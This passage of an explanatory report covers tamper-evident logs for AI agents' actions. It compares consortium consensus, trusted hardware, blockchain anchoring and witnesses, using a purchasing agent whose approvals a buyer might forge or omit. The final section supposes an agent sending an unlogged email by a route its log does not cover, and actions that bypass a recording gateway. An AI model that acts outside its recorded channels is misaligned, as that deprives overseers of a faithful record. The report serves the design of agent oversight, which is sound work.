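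The two can also lie to anyone who follows PBFT's rule of accepting two matching answers. A court should therefore ask for the entry with three members' signatures. The fast version of PBFT doesn't provide these. It uses authentication codes that only the receiving server can check, and Castro and Liskov note that such codes can't be used to prove anything to a third party. Fabric is better suited to disputes. *A Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus Library for Hyperledger Fabric* (Barger, Manevich and colleagues, 2021) describes its Byzantine version, which attaches the signatures of 2f + 1 servers to every block (a batch of entries), or three signatures when there are four servers.

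The protection also depends on who the members are. The buyer may pay the auditor, and the insurer's interests depend on whose losses it covers. If both would side with the buyer, the seller is outvoted three to one. Before joining, the seller should count how many members could plausibly cheat together, because it is protected only if no more than f do.

### What the members can do that witnesses can't

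The members must accept each entry's number before the entry counts, so nobody can swap entries 6 and 7 afterwards. When entries arrive at almost the same time, the leader can still choose which comes first, but the members can agree on rules that limit this. In Fabric, every server checks each entry in a proposed block before voting. The group could use such a check to refuse any purchase order above the spending limit unless an approval for the same sum is already in the log.

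Members can also get an entry recorded when the leader ignores it. In the version by Barger and colleagues, the sender gives each entry to all the servers. If the leader hasn't included it after one timeout, the other servers forward it to the leader, and after a second timeout they start replacing the leader. So the buyer can't keep the seller's confirmation, entry 8, out of the log. This process protects entry 6 much less, because the manager's approval starts on the buyer's own systems and nobody else can submit it.

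Someone who downloads the log from a single server could get an outdated copy, so Fabric's software takes full blocks from one server and only the short headers from the rest. If enough of the others stay ahead of the first for too long, the software switches to another server.

Finally, every member has a complete copy. If the buyer's disk fails the week before a hearing, the seller still has the approval.

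The copies are also a serious drawback, because the seller's server would hold a record of everything the purchasing agent buys from the seller's competitors. Castro and Liskov don't try to solve this, and warn that a faulty server may leak what it stores. The buyer could log only hashes, but then the seller would have no copy of the approval itself. Fabric provides channels, which are separate ledgers for chosen groups of organisations. The buyer could open one for each supplier and record only that supplier's deals there. But each channel numbers its own entries, so an auditor would again have to rely on timestamps to order the agent's actions across suppliers.

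### How long an entry takes

Most of the delay comes from distance. Suppose the buyer's server is in Belgium, the seller's in Finland, the auditor's in South Carolina and the insurer's in Oregon. *Simple-IT* (2026), which presents a newer consensus protocol, lists round-trip times between Google data centres there, from 31 milliseconds between Belgium and Finland to 160 between Finland and Oregon. In the table, each message takes half a round trip, and the times exclude computing. The agent and the leader are both in Belgium.

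| Server | Receives the proposal | Sends its commit message | Adds entry 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, Belgium | 0 ms | 92 ms | 118 ms |
| Seller, Finland | 16 ms | 102 ms | 128 ms |
| Auditor, South Carolina | 46 ms | 72 ms | 138 ms |
| Insurer, Oregon | 65 ms | 78 ms | 158 ms |

The seller's confirmation reaches Belgium after about 143 milliseconds, and the agent then has the two confirmations it needs. So the exposure window for a submitted approval is a fraction of a second, compared with about a minute for a log with witnesses. The buyer can still change the approval before submitting it.

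Real systems take longer because they also collect entries into blocks, check signatures and write to disk. *A Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Ordering Service for the Hyperledger Fabric Blockchain Platform* (2017) measured a prototype spread over four continents. Barger and colleagues compared their later version with Raft but reported only throughput, not latency. The newer *Mysticeti* (2023) lets every server propose blocks at the same time and treats the links between blocks as votes. *Sharpedo* (2026) rates Mysticeti the fastest protocol available and reports that the public blockchain Sui has adopted it.

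| System | Test conditions | Entries per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric prototype, 2017 | 5 servers in Oregon, Ireland, Sydney, São Paulo and Virginia | Over 1,000 | Within 0.5 s |
| Fabric with Byzantine consensus, 2021 | 7 servers, local network | 2,500 | Not reported |
| The same | 7 servers around the world | 1,200 | Not reported |
| Fabric with Raft, 2021 | 5 servers, local network | 13,000 | Not reported |
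| The same | 5 servers around the world | 3,000 | Not reported |
| Mysticeti, 2023 | 10 and 50 servers, no faults | 50,000 to 400,000 | Under 1 s |

The half-second figure comes from a variant that gives some servers more votes than others. The ordinary protocol took nearly twice as long. Fabric's developers never adopted that prototype, so its results are only a rough guide to the current software's speed.

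Any of these systems could handle the purchasing agent, which produces little more than one entry a second. But the 2021 figures come from blocks of 1,000 entries, with each entry about 4 kilobytes. The agent would need over 14 minutes to fill a block that size, so its log should use much smaller blocks.

Good test results are also weak evidence of performance under attack. *BlueBottle* describes how to measure these protocols while servers are lying as an open research question. A dishonest leader that answers just before every timeout could make the log far slower than the table indicates.

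### What it costs to run

Storage is cheap even in four copies. At 4 kilobytes an entry, the agent's 100,000 daily entries take up 400 megabytes a day on each server, or about 580 gigabytes a year across all four. A self-kept log needs at most 73 gigabytes a year.

Maintenance is a bigger problem. When one of four servers is down for an upgrade, the log stops unless the other three are all working and honest. LF Decentralized Trust therefore recommends at least seven servers, although four is the minimum. To reach seven, the group would have to find three more organisations. The existing members could run the extra servers instead, but a dishonest company with two servers counts as two faults, the most that seven servers can tolerate.

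Each organisation also has to guard its signing key, since anyone who steals the insurer's key can vote as the insurer. Fabric can add and remove servers without stopping, and it records the changes in the ledger. But the group still has to decide who may join or leave, including whether a new insurer gets the old one's vote and how many members it takes to expel the seller. Years later, a court that reads entry 6 also has to check its signatures against the group's members at the time it was signed.

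All of this assumes that servers fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend that each have its own administrator and root password, and run different software and a different operating system. All four members of the buyer's group would probably install the same version of Fabric, perhaps in the same cloud region, and the smaller members might hire the same contractor to look after it. One bug or outage could then stop every server at once, and a contractor with access to three servers could sign anything. Having separate teams write their own versions of the software wouldn't fully prevent shared bugs. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about Castro and Liskov's paper, points out that separate teams tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

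Requiring several operators to agree on every entry is excessive for a single order worth 40,000 euros. It makes more sense for a group of companies whose agents trade with each other every day and who can share the cost. Hyperledger Fabric's documentation suggests Byzantine consensus where "true decentralization is required". In other cases, companies can use Raft, which is faster and needs fewer servers.

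### Trusting a chip instead of a fourth member

Tolerating servers that send false messages takes extra resources, mainly because they can send conflicting messages to different servers. Special hardware can prevent this. In Attested Append-Only Memory (A2M), a design by Chun and colleagues, each server has a small trusted component that records its statements. The server can add statements to this record but can't replace them, so it can't vote for an approval as entry 6 and later sign a refusal under the same number.

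Three members are enough to tolerate one liar if a trusted component stops each member from voting for two conflicting entries, because any two groups of two share a member. *Right to History* reports that A2M, one such component, lets PBFT tolerate faults in up to half of the servers instead of a third, and reduces performance by about 4%.

If the buyer breaks its own component, it can vote for both versions again. It could then agree with the seller on an approval and with the auditor on a refusal, just as in an ordinary group of three. The group has saved the cost of a fourth server, but a single broken component can now split the log.

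Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) relies more heavily on hardware. It runs the whole ledger program inside a protected area of the processor, which the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The processor also signs a statement of which program is running, which the other members can check before they let the server join. Since nobody should be able to make the program send false messages, CCF can use a protocol similar to Raft, which is faster and needs only a majority to agree. CCF also keeps the ledger's contents secret from the people who run the machines, which could solve the buyer's problem with competitors' data.

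If the protection fails, the buyer could read everything the ledger holds. It could also make its server send false messages, and a protocol like Raft has no defence against a leader that does this. A single compromised leader might then be able to sign a false history, which in PBFT would take several compromised members. The buyer has the machine in its own building, so it has time to work on an attack. All the members also depend on the company that makes the processor, and a design flaw would affect every server with that processor.

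### A ledger beside LangChain agents

Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents connected to a Fabric ledger in *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines*. The agents, built with the LangChain toolkit, handled health alerts, restocking and traffic signals. Simulated services carried out their actions.

Before each action, the agent sends a proposal to the ledger. A program on the ledger checks whether the agent is on an approved list and whether the action stays within set limits. If so, it records and approves the proposal. The agent acts only after this approval, then logs a hash of the result.

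Over 50 trials, decisions took an average of 1.82 seconds with the ledger and 1.42 seconds without it. The ledger step took 350 to 450 milliseconds, while the model's reasoning took 900 to 1,200 milliseconds. Throughput fell by 18%, and queues formed with more than 50 agents. The version with the ledger blocked 14 unsafe actions that the version without it carried out.

The timings suggest that an agent can wait for a ledger without becoming much slower. The 14 blocked actions are weaker evidence for ledgers, because the comparison system had no checks and an ordinary program with the same rules could have blocked the same actions. The experiment also didn't test agreement between companies that distrust each other. The network had three servers that stored the ledger but only one service that put entries in order, and Jan and colleagues don't report who ran them.

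### Should the agent wait for the log?

If the purchasing agent waits for entry 6 to commit before sending the order, nobody can later claim that the order came first. If it doesn't wait, the buyer has a short time after the order goes out in which the approval can still change.

Waiting for the operators to agree on each entry would waste hours. Handled one after another, 100,000 entries a day would take four hours at 143 milliseconds each, or eleven hours at the 0.4 seconds that Jan and colleagues measured. Brömme recommends immediately committing high-impact events, such as approvals, data transfers and privilege changes, and collecting routine ones into batches. The purchasing agent could then request quotes without waiting and wait only before it spends money.

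An agent should wait for the final result before acting. In PBFT, servers can send a tentative reply one step early, which saves a message delay. Three matching tentative replies guarantee that the entry will commit, but with fewer, a change of leader can still undo the entry. An agent that acted on a single tentative reply might send an order whose approval later disappears from the log.

Even if the agent waits carefully, it can't record and act at the same moment, so it might log the order and crash before sending it. It should log its intention beforehand and the outcome afterwards, as the agents in Jan and colleagues' experiment do. If the outcome entry is missing, the buyer has to ask the seller whether the order arrived.

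### When the log is down

A log with four members stops when two are unreachable. If a network failure separates two servers from the other two, neither pair can continue. *Cassandra* (2026) describes a protocol whose servers keep ordering entries provisionally during such a split. This lets work continue, but the entries aren't final, so the buyer shouldn't treat an approval among them as agreed.

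Whether the agent should stop too depends on what it does. An agent that raises alarms about patients, like one in Jan and colleagues' experiment, should continue, because a missing record does less harm than a missing alarm. An order for parts can usually wait an hour, and it already had to wait for the purchasing manager.

Both rules are open to abuse. If the agent always stops, any two members can halt the buyer's purchasing by switching off their servers, and the seller might be tempted to do this during a price negotiation. If the agent always continues, a buyer who wants to keep a deal out of the log can arrange an outage. The agent can save its entries locally and submit them later, but until then they are only a self-kept log, so the exposure window lasts as long as the outage.

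A reasonable compromise is to let the agent keep ordering up to a fixed total, perhaps 5,000 euros per outage, but hold back anything that needs a human's approval. The members should agree on the limit in advance, and the first entry after an outage should record how long it lasted. The seller can enforce the rule for its own deals by refusing to ship until it has entry 6 with three members' signatures, so the buyer's agent gains nothing by ordering while the log is down.

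## What does anchoring a log to a public blockchain add?

Four companies that keep a log together need four servers and rules about who may join. The buyer can get part of that protection alone if it keeps the log on its own server and regularly publishes the latest Merkle root on a public blockchain, where the buyer can't change or delete the root. A root published this way is called an anchor. Anyone can look it up years later, including a court that neither company expected to involve when the agent placed the order.

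Anchoring is cheap and works well against a buyer who decides to rewrite entry 6 after the price collapses. It is much weaker against a buyer who planned ahead by anchoring several versions of the log, because the blockchain accepts any hash and doesn't show how many logs the buyer keeps.

### From newspapers to Bitcoin

The idea is older than blockchains. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to date digital documents that would work even if the dating service was dishonest. The customer sends the service only a hash. The service numbers the request, adds the time and signs a certificate, which also contains linking information L from the previous request:

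L(n) = (time(n−1), customer(n−1), hash(n−1), H(L(n−1)))

Since L(n) contains a hash of L(n−1), each certificate depends on all the earlier ones. To insert a false certificate for last Monday, the service would have to change certificates that other customers already hold. Haber and Stornetta saw one way the service could still cheat, by preparing a chain of fake certificates longer than any sceptic would bother to follow.

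*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) made a fake chain much harder to pass off as real. It combined many customers' hashes in a tree and proposed printing the root in a newspaper, because libraries in many places keep copies. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with that day's hash in the *New York Times*, and notes that Bitcoin's founding paper cites both works.

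Bitcoin can serve the same purpose as the newspaper. It groups transactions into blocks, about one every ten minutes, and each block contains the hash of the one before. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. Replacing an old block means redoing that work for it and every later block, and overtaking the chain that the other miners are still extending.

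OpenTimestamps, a free service built by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, uses this method. Its servers combine all the hashes they receive in one second into a tree and pass the root to a "calendar" server, which later puts a single hash covering many such roots into a Bitcoin transaction. The user gets a provisional timestamp after about a second and can download the complete one a few hours later. Anyone with a copy of Bitcoin's block headers can check the complete timestamp without Todd's servers. The calendar server can't forge a timestamp, though it might never complete one.

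One transaction can cover any number of hashes, so OpenTimestamps can handle very large collections. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes how Peter Todd timestamped 750 million files. Dozens of companies use the service, according to slides from the SFSCON 2025 conference.

### Anchoring entry 6

The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the Agent Flight Recorder, anchors a log in batches. With batches of 100 entries, the buyer's software would do the following:

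1. Collect 100 entries, including entry 6. At the purchasing agent's rate, this takes about 86 seconds.
2. Build a Merkle tree over the batch, which gives the root M.
3. Hash M together with the value R anchored for the previous batch. This gives the new value to anchor, R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t−1)).
4. Send R(t) to a small program on the blockchain, called a smart contract. The contract stores it with the batch number, the sender's address, the time and a link to the previous anchor.
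5. Wait for finality, the point after which nobody can realistically remove the transaction from the chain.

Months later, the seller asks for entry 6 and its inclusion proof, which has seven hashes for a batch of 100. The seller recomputes M, hashes it with the previous anchor, and compares the result with the anchor on the chain. If the buyer has deleted a whole batch, the next anchor won't match the remaining log.

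The seller can do this without the payload, but needs the payload to learn what the manager approved, and the chain doesn't store it.

### What the anchor proves

An anchor proves that entry 6 existed in this exact form by a certain time. Brömme defines that time as the moment the chain verifiably includes the commitment and, if the chain has finality, the commitment is final.

A blockchain's timestamps can be imprecise. Todd estimates that the times in Bitcoin's blocks are very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. Anchoring could therefore expose an approval that the buyer wrote on Thursday and dated Monday, but it can't show whether the approval at 14:02:10 came before the order at 14:02:40.

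As with witnesses, the buyer can still swap entries 6 and 7 before it publishes the root. Having each agent anchor its own entries doesn't help much because, as Brömme points out, the order on the chain can depend on fees and network delays. He proposes an "evidence controller" that numbers the events and links them by hash before anchoring them. If the buyer runs the controller, the seller still has to trust the buyer to number the events correctly before anchoring them.

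An anchor, like any matching hash, doesn't show whether an entry is true or who wrote it. The sender's address shows only that somebody used the key for that address.

An anchor shows only the latest date an entry could have been written. Haber and Stornetta accept that, in general, time-stamping is evidence only against back-dating. Including something nobody could have predicted can show that an entry isn't older than it claims, a principle that Bayer and colleagues describe. If the buyer includes the hash of the newest block in entry 6, the buyer must have written the entry after that block and before the anchor.

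### The Agent Flight Recorder experiments

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python, mostly on synthetic data. They simulated an agent making 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds, including database queries, approvals and delegation to other agents. About 15% of the calls ran at the same time as others. They repeated the timing tests 30 times with different random data, all on one Apple computer. They also replayed five recordings of SWE-agent, a coding agent, containing 38 actions in total.

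The table compares five versions of the recorder, each of which adds one layer to the version before. The results are for 10,000 calls.

| Version | What it adds | Median time per entry | 95% of entries take less than | 99% of entries take less than | Bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain JSON text | 20.3 µs | 26.2 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Schema | Structured fields in a binary format | 6.0 µs | 8.2 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
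| Chain | A hash chain | 48.2 µs | 57.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| Merkle | A Merkle tree for every 100 entries | 48.8 µs | 60.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Full | Anchors on a blockchain | 47.6 µs | 60.2 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per entry to plain logging, which takes 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that it "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but these are the totals. On the SWE-agent recordings, the full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4.

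The median also leaves out the slowest step. One entry in every 100 closes a batch, and the software then takes about 30 milliseconds to build the tree and sign the blockchain transaction, not counting the time to send it over the network. The purchasing agent would close 1,000 batches a day, which would take about 30 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for all its other logging. This is still very little time, and the agent doesn't have to wait for it.

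Next, they tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten places, including the last two entries, and counted how often the verifier noticed.

| Attack | Baseline and Schema | Chain | Merkle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

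There were no false alarms. The chain missed only the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. The Merkle version caught that entry too, because the software had stored the entry's hash when it closed the batch.

The chain and Merkle results greatly overstate how well those versions would detect tampering in a dispute with the host, because they assume that the attacker changes an entry but leaves the stored hashes alone. The buyer would change entry 6, recompute the chain and rebuild the tree, and neither version would then detect the change. Only the anchored version would, and only for batches whose anchors are already on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues do state that their rates depend on what evidence the verifier has.

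In one test, a second version of the log branched off from the first, and its roots were compared with the first version's anchors. None matched at any of the ten places compared, as a hash function guarantees. The test didn't include a host that anchors both versions.

A last experiment measured how easily an investigator could find specific entries in the log. A text search of the plain log for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured fields returned only the correct one. For a delegated action, the text search returned 13 matches, and the structured search again returned only the correct one. This improvement comes from the entry format, so a log without anchors would benefit just as much.

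The experiment also included a dispute between two organisations. All five versions of the log contained the answer, but only the anchored one let an outsider check it without trusting either side. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that only on-chain anchoring allows neutral verification. This holds for the five versions they built, but none of them used a custodian, a timestamp service or witnesses.

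### What an anchor costs

The Ethereum blockchain measures computing work in units called gas. The sender pays for each unit in gwei, or billionths of the currency ETH. Layer-2 chains are cheaper blockchains that process transactions themselves and regularly post their data to Ethereum. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to the test network of one such chain, Base, and each anchor used an average of 91,800 gas.

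They then assumed a price of 30 gwei on Ethereum, 0.01 gwei on a layer-2 chain and $2,500 for one ETH. With 100 entries in a batch, 100,000 entries need 1,000 anchors:

- Ethereum: 91,800 × 30 gwei = 0.002754 ETH, or $6.885 per anchor and $6,885 for 1,000.
- Layer 2: 91,800 × 0.01 gwei = 0.000000918 ETH, or $0.0023 per anchor and $2.30 for 1,000.

The purchasing agent writes 100,000 entries a day, so these are daily costs. On Ethereum they would come to about $2.5 million a year, which is too much to pay to protect orders for parts.

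But fees have fallen far below those assumptions. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026) gives a median of 0.062 gwei on 26 November, with ETH at $1,692. At those prices, 1,000 anchors cost $9.63. A day later, Basis Desk's *Ethereum Schedules Glamsterdam on Hoodi Testnet for Dec. 15* (2026) showed a standard price of 0.37 gwei and ETH at $1,724, which raises the cost to $58.56. The table applies both sets of prices to the study's batch sizes. The exposure windows assume one entry a second, as the study does, and count only the time taken to fill a batch.

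| Entries per batch | Exposure window | Anchors | Layer 2, study's prices | Ethereum, study's prices | Ethereum, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 s | 10,000 | $22.95 | $68,850 | $96 to $586 |
| 50 | 50 s | 2,000 | $4.59 | $13,770 | $19 to $117 |
| 100 | 100 s | 1,000 | $2.30 | $6,885 | $10 to $59 |
| 500 | 8 min | 200 | $0.46 | $1,377 | $1.93 to $11.71 |
| 1,000 | 17 min | 100 | $0.23 | $689 | $0.96 to $5.86 |

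In the study, a layer-2 chain is 3,000 times cheaper than Ethereum. At November prices, it would be only 6 to 37 times cheaper if layer-2 gas still costs 0.01 gwei. At those prices, a company that anchors once an hour would pay between 23 cents and $1.41 a day on Ethereum, so it may have no reason to use a layer-2 chain.

The layer-2 figure is also too low, because the study multiplies gas by a gas price and leaves out the fee for data. Layer-2 chains pay Ethereum separately for the space their data takes up, in units called blobs, and generally pass the cost on to users. An anchor is only a few hundred bytes, so the missing amount is probably small, but it is hard to predict. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Ethereum se tensa, los blobs suben 400% y los rollups pagan* that blob fees jumped by 400% on 4 October.

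Ethereum's own fees are just as unsteady. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Mainnet Revenue Falls 88% Over Four Weeks to About $1.51 Million* (2026) implies that the network's weekly revenue was about eight times as high at the start of November as at the end. Basis Desk reports that Ethereum's next upgrade will reprice gas, so the amount of gas needed may change as well.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that a future recorder could use larger batches when fees rise. This would save money but give a dishonest buyer a good excuse for a long gap between anchors. They acknowledge that an operator may delay anchors on purpose and that somebody has to watch for this. The seller can monitor this at almost no cost because the anchors are public, and the contract between the companies could set a maximum gap.

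### Anchoring two histories

Todd describes a colleague who wrote one thing in a chat last year and now claims to have written another. A timestamp on the chat log doesn't prove the colleague is lying, because someone who expected the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting logs.

The buyer could do the same with the order. The manager approves it in log A and refuses it in log B, and the buyer anchors both logs on Monday. If the price of the part goes up, the buyer shows log A and demands delivery, and if the price collapses, the buyer shows log B. The chosen log passes every check, and its anchor does date from Monday. The other anchor is also public, but it is 32 random-looking bytes, so nobody can tell that it belongs to the buyer's other log.

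As a partial answer to this, Haber and Stornetta suggested that companies time-stamp a daily log of all their documents, so that by the time anyone knows which ones are incriminating, it is too late to change them. This works when a company can't guess which documents will matter. With the purchasing agent, the buyer can easily guess, because any approval above the spending limit is a possible way out of a contract. The buyer would need 20 extra logs to be able to disown any one of 20 open orders. A service such as OpenTimestamps would combine all their roots into one transaction, so the extra anchors would cost nothing.

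Bindschaedler and colleagues say that anchoring requires no advance agreement about where to publish commitments. But they also say that a verifier has to know which smart contract and sender address count, and that the operator should publish both, for example in a signed document. If two anchors from that address claim the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

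This rule works well once everyone knows the address, but the buyer can create a second address in seconds and use it for log B. The seller should therefore make sure that its agreement with the buyer names the address and the smart contract before the first order. Two companies can agree on an address more easily than on a custodian or a list of witnesses.

Tomescu and Devadas's *Catena* uses Bitcoin's rules to keep a log to a single history. Each statement in the log is part of a transaction that spends coins from the previous statement's transaction. Bitcoin doesn't let anyone spend the same coins twice, so each statement can have only one successor. A verifier needs the log's first transaction, Bitcoin's block headers (less than 35 megabytes when the paper was written) and about 600 bytes per statement. With earlier systems, a verifier had to download the entire blockchain, then almost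 90 gigabytes, to be sure that nobody was hiding a conflicting statement.

Catena still depends on everyone having the right first transaction, since the buyer could start two logs. It also guarantees only that everyone sees the same statements, so the verifier has to check whether they are consistent with each other. If the buyer publishes a root for six entries and later a root for eight, Bitcoin will accept the second root even if entry 6 has changed, whereas a witness would refuse to sign it. In the Flight Recorder's design, each anchor covers only its own batch and includes the previous anchor, so a later batch can't replace an earlier one.

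### Would witnesses do as well?

We can't tell from the study by Bindschaedler and colleagues what anchoring a log to a public blockchain adds, because they didn't test a witnessed log or any other alternative. They acknowledge this and leave the comparison for later. They do compare five methods by argument, and write that a transparency log requires trust in its operator. This overstates the trust required when a log has witnesses, because their purpose is to reduce it.

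They also concede that a transparency log or a timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who have already agreed on an auditor. The buyer and seller are close to that position, since they have a contract and could name witnesses in it. Witnesses who sign once a minute would leave a slightly shorter exposure window than an anchor every 86 seconds, and they would check each new checkpoint against the last.

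A blockchain is more useful when nobody knows who will want to check the log, or when the companies can't find enough independent witnesses, which is currently a problem. Tomescu and Devadas add that somebody might steal a witness's secret key, while Bitcoin has no such key.

The buyer could also use both, getting a checkpoint cosigned every minute and anchoring one every hour. If all the witnesses later turned dishonest, they could rewrite only the entries added since the last anchor. This protection would cost at most two dollars a day at November's prices, and it seems worth having.

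### What has to be trusted on the chain

**Miners and validators.** Bitcoin is safe as long as honest miners have most of the computing power. Its blocks never become formally final, so users commonly wait for six blocks, or about an hour. Ethereum relies on validators, who put up a deposit and lose it if they sign conflicting blocks. An Ethereum block normally becomes final after about 13 minutes. Reversing it would cost the attackers at least a third of all deposits, so nobody will attempt it over an order worth 40,000 euros. Miners or validators could also keep an anchor out, but only if all of them kept refusing to include it.

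On many layer-2 chains, one company runs the sequencer, the computer that orders transactions. The sequencer can delay an anchor or fail. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that users can usually bypass the sequencer by sending the transaction through the layer-2 chain's contract on Ethereum. The exposure window keeps growing until the anchor goes through.

The sequencer also weakens their claim that layer-2 chains make exposure windows of under a minute practical. It confirms a transaction within seconds, but can still drop or reorder it until the data is final on Ethereum, which takes at least another 13 minutes. The exposure window is therefore little more than the time it takes to fill a batch if the buyer acts alone, but much longer if the sequencer helps, even with smaller batches.

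Bitcoin and Ethereum will probably still be running if a dispute arises ten years after an order, and thousands of computers have copies of them. A layer-2 chain is riskier for long-lived evidence because the company behind it may shut it down. Ethereum's computers have to keep the blob data that layer-2 chains post for only about 18 days, so older layer-2 history depends on whoever archives it. A seller who relies on a layer-2 anchor should save the complete proof soon after the order.

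If somebody learns to find two inputs with the same hash, every earlier timestamp that depends on that hash function becomes doubtful. Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing timestamps with a newer method before the old one fails. The renewal has to time-stamp the document and its old certificate together. Haber and Stornetta first thought the certificate alone was enough, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this because a forger could later find a different document to fit the old certificate. Brömme's examples use SHA-512, which produces a longer hash than SHA-256, as a cautious choice for records that have to last.

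### Other anchors, and anchoring by risk

Brömme's architecture doesn't need a blockchain, although "blockchain-anchored" appears in his paper's subtitle. Its six steps are to capture an event, write it in a standard form, hash it, anchor the hash, issue a certificate and verify it later. A timestamp service, a transparency log or a ledger shared by several companies could anchor the hash instead. Brömme asks that somebody outside the environment where the agents run operate the anchor, and that outsiders be able to check for themselves that it includes the hash. An append-only log inside the buyer's own company wouldn't qualify. He also wants the designers to state whom they trust for availability and ordering.

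This argument is convincing. Surety's hash in the newspaper serves much the same purpose as a Bitcoin transaction, though it appears less often. Todd designed OpenTimestamps so that one timestamp could eventually carry confirmations from several independent sources, including conventional timestamp services. A buyer who used two of these sources would not depend on either alone.

Brömme doesn't report any tests of the architecture. Its main weakness, which he acknowledges, is that someone who controls the recording software can suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. He suggests signed events, keys stored in hardware, and limits on who may send anchors. Splitting a key among several people or machines helps only if they are independent, because otherwise one compromised organisation can hold all the shares. He also proposes a monitor that regularly compares the stored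 records with their anchors and then anchors its own reports. An auditor could use these reports to narrow down when somebody changed a record.

Brömme's rule of anchoring by risk, which commits approvals and other high-impact events at once and batches the rest, also saves money and reduces what outsiders can infer. If the purchasing agent has 20 approvals a day and sends everything else in hourly batches, it needs 44 anchors a day. These would cost between 42 cents and $2.58 on Ethereum at November's prices, or $303 at the study's prices. The approval in entry 6 would be on the chain within seconds and final in about 15 minutes, while a quote request could take up to an hour to be anchored.

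With separate anchors, a competitor who finds the buyer's address can count the buyer's large approvals and see when each one happened. The buyer can hide this by sending an anchor every few minutes, whether or not there is anything new, which costs a few dollars a day at these prices.

The buyer's software also decides which events are high-risk. A dishonest buyer could class entry 6 as routine and gain up to an hour to change it. The contract can prevent this by listing the entries that need their own anchor, such as every approval above the agent's spending limit. The seller can then check for the anchor before it ships the parts.

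## How can anyone tell that an action was never recorded?

Anchoring every large approval protects entry 6 only if the buyer writes entry 6. Suppose the manager approves the order but the buyer's software never logs the approval. The log then has entries numbered 1 to 7, and the order comes right after the agent's request for approval. Nobody has edited or deleted anything, so the log passes the checks in every hosting design.

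| Who hosts the log | What happens to the seven entries |
|---|---|
| The buyer alone | All six hash comparisons succeed |
| A custodian | It accepts seven valid records and signs seven receipts |
| Four companies together | Their servers agree on all seven entries and their order |
| The buyer, with witnesses | Each checkpoint extends the last one, so the witnesses cosign it |
| The buyer, with a blockchain | The blockchain stores the root, as it would any other 32 bytes |

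The four companies could refuse any large order that has no logged approval, but the buyer could then leave the order out of the log too. The seller would notice that its order was missing, but an auditor wouldn't notice missing orders to other suppliers.

Catching an omission requires a second record, which the buyer doesn't control, of the same event. It could come from a gateway that carries the agent's traffic, from the service the agent called, or from a recorder built into the machine.

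### Gaps in the numbering

If actions are numbered as they happen, one that is missing from the log leaves a gap in the sequence. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed architecture for investigating agents, places recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers everything that passes through its channel. If tool calls 41 and 43 reach the log without 42, the gap triggers an alarm as soon as 43 arrives.

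This works only on channels that have a recorder. If the agent runs a script that sends an email directly, the email never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. None of the five channels carries the manager's decision either, unless she answers through a tool that the agent calls. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and ask operators to publish, in advance, a list of the channels they record and the ones they know they don't. A court could then distinguish evidence that nobody collected from evidence that has gone missing.

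Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated losses in recorded agent sessions and used the gateway's numbers to estimate how many actions there had been. When the logs lost records one at a time, the 95% confidence interval contained the true total in 94.4% of trials. When one action in twenty bypassed the gateway and so was never numbered, the interval contained the true total in only 0.2% of trials.

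### Two histories, one log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm requires a person to approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends each email. A separate authorisation server records each approval as a "grant". The signatures and hash chain in the agent's log for March verify, but the log lists three emails and the mail gateway shows four.

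The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. The server has no grant for that email, but the policy covers only the agent, so the chapter calls the case undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

Without the gateway, nobody would know there was a question. Consider two possible histories:

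- The agent sends emails A and B, and both have grants.
- The agent sends A and B with grants, then sends C without one and doesn't log it.

The agent's log is identical in both histories, but the claim that every email had a grant is true in the first and false in the second. Anyone who judges the claim from the log alone must give the same answer for both, and either "true" or "false" would be wrong for one of them. The only safe answer is that the log isn't enough to tell whether the claim is true.

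Email C was never logged, so it changes no hash, signature or checkpoint, and better cryptography can't help detect it. What would help is a record that the firm's agent team can't alter and that differs depending on whether the email was sent.

The seven-entry log of the order has the same problem. It has no entry for the manager's approval, either because she never approved the order or because the buyer didn't log her approval. A court that reads only the log can't tell which, so the missing entry shouldn't count as proof for the buyer. The contract could specify who bears the loss when the log lacks an entry.

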